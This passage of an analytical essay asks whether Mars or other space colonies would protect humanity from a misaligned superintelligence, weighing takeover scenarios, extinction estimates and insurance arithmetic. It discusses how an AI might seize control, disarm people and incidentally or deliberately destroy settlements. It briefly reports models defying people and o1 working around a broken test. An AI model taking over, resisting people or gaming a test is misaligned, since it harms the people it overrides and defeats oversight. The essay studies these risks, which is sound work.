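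The main objection is that outsiders could spend their resources on many other things, so one of them would have to want these particular people alive enough to outbid everyone with other plans. Some might prefer a record of humanity to living humans, in which case the AI could scan people's brains, let them die and sell the copies later. A commenter in the same discussion argued that a stored copy would also appeal to more buyers. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something people considered as bad as death.

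Nobody knows whether anyone exists who would trade with the system for living humans. Even if someone does, they might be satisfied with the humans on Earth. They would have reason to trade separately for a settlement only if they cared about every individual or found something unusual about the settlers.

### Whether people would fight back

John Clark Levin (2026), in a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that purely incidental extinction is unlikely because people would resist desperately if they saw that the oceans were about to boil. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat.

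Levin thinks an AI's industry could kill billions of people by accident only if the AI first disarmed everyone almost instantly. The AI would also need an oddly specific level of concern for people, enough to take power without killing them but too little to stop its factories from killing them later.

Levin expects either almost everyone or almost no one to die. He compares this to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board. Hospitals, armies and power grids limit losses until they fail, and then losses rise sharply. Across all futures, including those without a takeover, he gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a few people in something like a zoo, a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent of people, and an 8 per cent chance of anything in between. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89 per cent of people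 to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50 per cent.

He also doubts that a rogue superintelligence would weigh losses and gains as coolly as Greenblatt's argument requires. He writes that when current models defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or knowingly malicious persona. Reports of such behaviour in 2026 show that a capable model can act against people's wishes without any sensible plan. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 worked around a broken test, which showed that a model can also do unexpected things simply by persisting with its task. None of these models controlled an economy or had to choose between expanding faster and keeping people alive, so their behaviour is weak evidence about whether an indifferent superintelligence would give up a little growth to spare a settlement.

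A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made a related argument that people would fight anyone who tried to take them apart for their atoms. The commenter reasoned that fighting would take resources, that other AIs might stop trusting a system that attacked people, and that the atoms are hardly worth having. This is a fairly good reply to Yudkowsky's line about atoms, but a weaker one to the threat from a swarm, which doesn't need to attack anybody. The collectors would shade a planet just by operating as usual, and sparing the people there would take extra work.

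Levin's objection concerns humanity as a whole and is much weaker for a small, distant settlement. A city of 100,000 people on Mars would have almost no army. A spacecraft taking the usual fuel-saving route from Mars to Mercury would take nearly six months, and the system would detect it on the way. If the superintelligence already controlled Earth, it would have effectively disarmed the settlers without acting against them. They could resist as desperately as Levin expects without affecting the construction plan, so their deaths could be incidental even if most deaths on Earth were deliberate.

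But his point about sudden collapse applies even more strongly to a settlement than to Earth. A sealed city might cope with shortages for years, but nearly everyone would die within days once its air supply or last reactor failed.

The exception is a settlement that could do real damage. To outlast a swarm, a Mars city would need its own semiconductor factory, and people who can make advanced chips might eventually build a second superintelligence. A system would therefore have the most reason to deliberately destroy the settlements best able to survive on their own.

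## What this means for colonies as a hedge

A settlement that could survive on its own would be the most useful as a hedge, because it could keep humanity going if a disaster killed everyone on Earth. Advocates of space settlement have relied on this argument for decades. The settlement's value as a hedge against a superintelligence depends on whether it could survive when people on Earth did not.

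### The case for colonies as insurance

Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, has called Mars "life insurance for life collectively" in reference to the Sun's slow expansion, according to Fox News' *Mars is life insurance for life collectively, says Elon Musk*. SpaceX's 2026 share prospectus, which includes nearer dangers, mentions a Mars colony of at least a million people and warns that living on one planet exposes humanity to existential threats (Fortune, 2026). City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* quotes a passage that calls a single planetary home "a single point of failure" and says people should not share the fate of the dinosaurs.

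According to an Economist editorial about Musk's plans, Hawking similarly argued that people on one planet are defenceless against a supervirus, a malevolent AI or a nuclear war. The editorial called such fears "claptrap", arguing that extinction requires killing everyone, which neither diseases nor wars do.

*The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, defended Musk. It estimated the natural risk of extinction at no more than about one in a million per year, but argued that human-made risks are far higher. Mars would offer some protection from those, since a long spaceflight acts as a quarantine and weapons would have to cross interplanetary space. The post concluded that a second world would at least halve the total risk, though it conceded that a malevolent AI was unlikely to spare one of the two worlds.

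How much a second world would reduce the risk of extinction depends on whether survivors resettle a world after a disaster empties it. Suppose each world has an independent 10 per cent chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone there. The chance of both worlds suffering one in the same century is 1 per cent, so if survivors always resettled the empty world before the next century, the risk of extinction would fall tenfold. If they never resettled it, humanity would last on average only about one and a half times as long as it would with one world.

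### What Hassabis told Musk

In 2012 Musk showed SpaceX's factory to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Accounts of their conversation differ. In the New York Times version, which Gizmodo quotes, Musk described Mars as an escape from overpopulation and other dangers. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them too. Musk reportedly had no answer, and soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind.

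*The Control Key*, a Time article on Magzter, gives a different version of Hassabis's exchange with Musk. In it, Musk said Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. AI is then one more reason to go to Mars, whereas in the New York Times version it is a reason why going might not help.

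Musk has since taken both positions. When a CNBC interviewer suggested in 2014 that people could escape hostile robots by going to Mars, he answered, "The AI will chase us there pretty quickly", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. That October he said an apocalypse would more likely than not follow people from Earth, International Business Times' *Elon Musk* reported. But by 2017 he was describing a settlement as a "bolt-hole" in case AI went rogue, according to Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017).

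In an interview that Tablet magazine released on 1 December 2026, Musk proposed storing copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. He was concerned about threats including the loss of control of AI, according to Mironov's *Маск призвал защитить достижения цивилизации от глобальных катастроф* (2026). *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese translation, records that he also hoped superintelligence would protect humanity.

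An archive would not keep anyone alive to read it, but it is easier to protect than a city because it needs no air, light or food. Machines that dug up the Moon or Mars would destroy any copies there, but a copy drifting in deep space would contain too little material to be worth collecting.

In February 2026 Musk said SpaceX would build a city on the Moon before one on Mars, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*. Truthdig's *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars* reports that he thinks the Moon city could take less than ten years and the Mars city more than 20. The Moon would be one of the first places an expanding superintelligence mined, so the colony that people could build soonest would be a particularly weak hedge against AI.

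### The arithmetic

A colony's value as a hedge is the chance that it saves humanity from extinction:

*H* = Σ *pᵢ* × *sᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the chance that a particular cause kills everyone on Earth, and *sᵢ* is the chance that the colony then survives without Earth's help. The sum covers every cause and assumes that at most one happens.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet impact, 1 in 30 from an engineered pandemic and 1 in 10 from misaligned AI. These are personal judgements, and they are somewhat too high as estimates of extinction risk because they include disasters that permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone.

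Suppose a self-sufficient Mars colony already exists, would certainly survive an asteroid impact on Earth, and would have an 80% chance of surviving an engineered pandemic. The colony would then reduce the risk of human extinction from asteroids by 0.0001 percentage points and from engineered pandemics by 2.7 percentage points. The rest of its value as a hedge would depend on whether it could survive misaligned AI.

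| Colony's chance of surviving misaligned AI | Added by the AI case | Total chance that the colony saves humanity | Share of the three risks it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 2.7% | 20% |
| 10% | 1 point | 3.7% | 28% |
| 25% | 2.5 points | 5.2% | 39% |
| 50% | 5 points | 7.7% | 58% |

Protection against asteroids adds little to a colony's value as a hedge, although the extinction of the dinosaurs is the most familiar argument for leaving Earth. Even a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving misaligned AI would add as much value as certain survival of an asteroid impact.

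AI is also the most important case in other forecasts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the typical biosecurity expert gave 1 per cent for engineered diseases. The ratio is the same as Ord's, so the colony's value would still nearly triple as its chance of surviving AI rose from zero to 50 per cent. Forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38 per cent for AI and 0.01 per cent for engineered diseases. On those figures, the colony's value would rise from less than 0.01 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

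A colony can't serve as a hedge until it can survive without Earth. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) cites work suggesting that a Mars colony able to feed a million people would take at least a hundred years to build, which is at least as long as the period Ord's estimates cover. A smaller colony might become self-sufficient sooner, but it would have fewer people to make spare parts.

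Refuges on Earth would also reduce what a colony adds. Practical Ethics notes that they would be cheap compared with settling Mars, although people dispute how well they would work. If bunkers saved enough people to rebuild after half of the pandemics that would otherwise cause extinction, what the colony adds by guarding against pandemics would fall from 2.7 to 1.3 percentage points. A commenter on the post pointed out that Earth would be far more habitable than Mars even after a full nuclear war.

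The best argument for paying for a distant colony is that it might survive disasters that bunkers couldn't. Ord estimates that misaligned AI is the largest of these risks, but it is also the one a colony is least likely to survive.

### Why hiding and neutrality don't help

Hassabis and Musk both expressed the familiar worry that machines would pursue people to Mars. Settlers could try to give a pursuer no reason to come. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that some settlements would cut off contact with other worlds so that a misaligned AI could not transmit itself to them by radio. In the discussion, the post's author argued that a system would need "a strange set of motives" to attack these settlements physically.

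That is a reasonable reply to the fear of pursuit, but the system could destroy the hermits incidentally, without any motive that concerns them. Being hard to find doesn't protect them from a system that isn't looking for them.

| Precaution | Against a system that hunts people | Against an indifferent system that is building |
|---|---|---|
| Radio silence | Makes the settlement harder to find and keeps out hostile software | No help, because a swarm shades silent cities too |
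| Neutrality or disarmament | Removes one reason to attack | No help, because the plan doesn't depend on what settlers do |
| Living underground | Hides the settlement and protects it from some weapons | Little help, because machines heat or remove the ground |
| Reactors and large stores | Little help | Could keep the city going for years or decades in the dark |
| Living far from useful material and sunlight | Makes the settlement harder to reach | Works until the machines want what is there |

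Staying silent could even harm a settlement. If the system cared slightly about people, settlers would want it to know where they were and what they needed, since it could easily overlook a small settlement. But if it saw people as rivals, revealing their location could get the settlers killed. They would have to choose without knowing which kind of system they faced.

### Whether Earth and a colony share one fate

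A commenter on the same post asked why an AI would bother to kill the Sentinelese, an isolated people on an island in the Indian Ocean. Many of the possible answers, such as a need for all available material, would also apply to a colony on Pluto. Conversely, if a system spared a colony out of slight kindness or in hope of a reward, it would probably spare Earth for the same reason.

A colony works as a hedge only if everyone on Earth dies and the colony survives. It makes no difference to humanity's survival if both populations survive or both die. A system might also destroy the colony while people on Earth survive.

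The colony alone could survive if a system killed everyone on Earth to remove potential rivals and then, once secure, stopped expanding or left room for the remaining people. If it wanted humanity to continue, it would have a special reason to protect the last settlement. But such a system could also have kept a few people alive on Earth, in which case the colony would not have been necessary.

Alternatively, industry could make Earth too hot for people but stop growing before it harmed the colony, because the AI might reach its goal, break down or lose a war with another AI. Growth would have to stop soon, though. Once industry's waste heat equalled the sunlight Earth absorbs, which is far more than people could survive, it would need only about 32 more doublings to use the Sun's whole output. That would take 32 years if industry doubled every year, but less than two years if it doubled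 every three weeks.

Greenblatt's estimates give a rough size for this middle ground. In them, the takeover itself accounts for about a fifth of the chance of extinction after an AI takeover. If the colony survived half the cases in which the takeover itself killed everyone on Earth, it would survive about 10 per cent of all cases in which AI did so. Cases in which expansion stopped early might add a few percentage points. The figure should be lower if Levin is right that either almost everyone or almost no one would die.

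An estimate of 5 to 15 per cent therefore seems reasonable for the chance that an already self-sufficient colony would survive a superintelligence that kills everyone on Earth. In the example based on Ord's estimates, that would add 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points to the colony's value as a hedge. To justify 50 per cent, an advocate would have to explain why a system that kills everyone on Earth would so often leave a colony on Mars alive.

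### Whether partial insurance is worth buying

Ord reached a similar conclusion by asking which risks would strike several planets together. Disease, war and tyranny are somewhat more likely to affect one planet if they affect another. But he described misaligned AI as "almost completely correlated" across planets, so a colony would do little to reduce that risk.

Gottlieb agrees with Ord about AI but still favours settlement. He argues that a disaster must reach every group of people to cause extinction, so having groups that don't share disasters makes extinction much less likely. Misaligned AI is an exception, but nobody expected colonies to remove every risk. In an earlier paper, *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019), he compared a colony to health insurance, which people should buy before they are dying, and argued that Mars could be a stepping stone to safer places.

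Gottlieb is right that partial insurance can be worth having. But in the three-risk example, misaligned AI makes up three-quarters of the danger, so a colony that almost never survived it would protect against little more than a quarter of the danger at best. Whether the colony was worth building would depend heavily on its cost and on what else the money could fund, such as work to make AI safer.

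In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that treating colonies as a hedge is extremely imprudent. He thought success was unlikely and warned of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when insured. Moral hazard could easily cancel the benefit. If the chance of an AI disaster were 10 per cent and a colony survived one in ten such disasters, the colony would cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 9. But if trust in the colony made people careless enough to raise the chance of a disaster to just over 11 per cent, the chance of extinction would return to 10.

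Deudney also thought settlement would create new dangers. Earth and its colonies might go to war, since no government above them would keep the peace. Equipment for deflecting asteroids could also aim them at Earth. He expected settlers to relax restraints on dangerous technology, including superintelligence.

Gottlieb replies that settlers would have no reason to relax restraints on AI, because they would know that distance doesn't protect them from it. He adds that asteroid defences based around the solar system could stop more natural impacts. The first reply is too optimistic, since even Musk, who once said that AI would chase people to Mars, later called a settlement a bolt-hole. As for the second, large natural impacts are so rare that, on Ord's figures, preventing all of them would reduce the risk by only one in a million per century. Even a small chance of a deliberate strike could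 outweigh that benefit.

### Whether settlement would end the time of perils

Some people think humanity is passing through a time of perils, when the risk of extinction is high but will later fall. The philosopher David Thorstad examines this hypothesis in *High risk, low reward*. His simplest model gives every century the same value and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected number of future centuries is then

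(1 − *r*) / *r*

If the risk of extinction stayed at 20 per cent per century, humanity could expect to survive four more centuries, compared with 999 at 0.1 per cent. If the risk stays high, preventing one disaster gains little time before the next. Thorstad argues that reducing extinction risk can have enormous value in a dangerous world only if the danger ends soon. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century now but will later fall to 0.1 per cent. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent would add about 16 centuries to humanity's expected survival if the danger lasted two centuries, but only about a tenth of a century if it lasted 50.

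Thorstad doubts that settling other planets would end the danger. Settlement would help mainly with natural risks, and he notes that Ord put these at 1 in 10,000 combined over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks. Thorstad also finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that controlled all life on Earth but was "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

Under Thorstad's model, the three risks in the example add up to about 13 per cent per century, which gives humanity 6.5 expected centuries. A colony would raise that to 8.4 if it never survived misaligned AI, 9.3 if it survived 10 per cent of the time, and about 17 if it survived half the time. These gains are worth having, but they support Thorstad's view that a Mars colony would not make humanity safe. His paper leaves out the possibility that a well-behaved AI could end the time of perils by managing the other risks.

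### What survivors and extra time are worth

*Space settlement and the time of perils* argues, in reply to Thorstad, that only a few settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. Its example is ten settlements spread around the solar system. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be 65 per cent. But if one superintelligence's choices decided the fate of all ten, the chance would still be 10 per cent. Settlements around the same Sun would be much closer to the second case, although a comet city with a fusion reactor might outlast a Mars city that relied on sunlight.

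The author also suggests that some settlements might survive by giving up modern technology or by building a superintelligence to guard them. Neither idea helps much here, because people in a sealed city couldn't breathe without modern technology, and an expanding system would have a strong reason to destroy a rival superintelligence.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković warns in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that such doubts could delay settlement and the good future it might bring. He has also argued that a civilisation spread over many light years could have years to prepare for a disaster elsewhere. Thorstad accepts that this might protect people's distant descendants, but he doesn't expect settlement on that scale for many millennia.

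Even a settlement that eventually died would give its people more life. If a city of 100,000 outlived Earth by 30 years, its residents would gain three million years of life between them. Those years would matter to them whether or not humanity survived, and they might use the time to launch an archive or send a ship further out.

Extra time can save a species only if conditions improve before that time runs out. They probably would after a pandemic or an asteroid strike, because the disease would run out of hosts or the dust would settle, and colonists who had held on for ten years could return to Earth. If a Dyson swarm had blocked their sunlight, they would still be in the dark after ten years, and the machines might by then have begun dismantling Earth itself.
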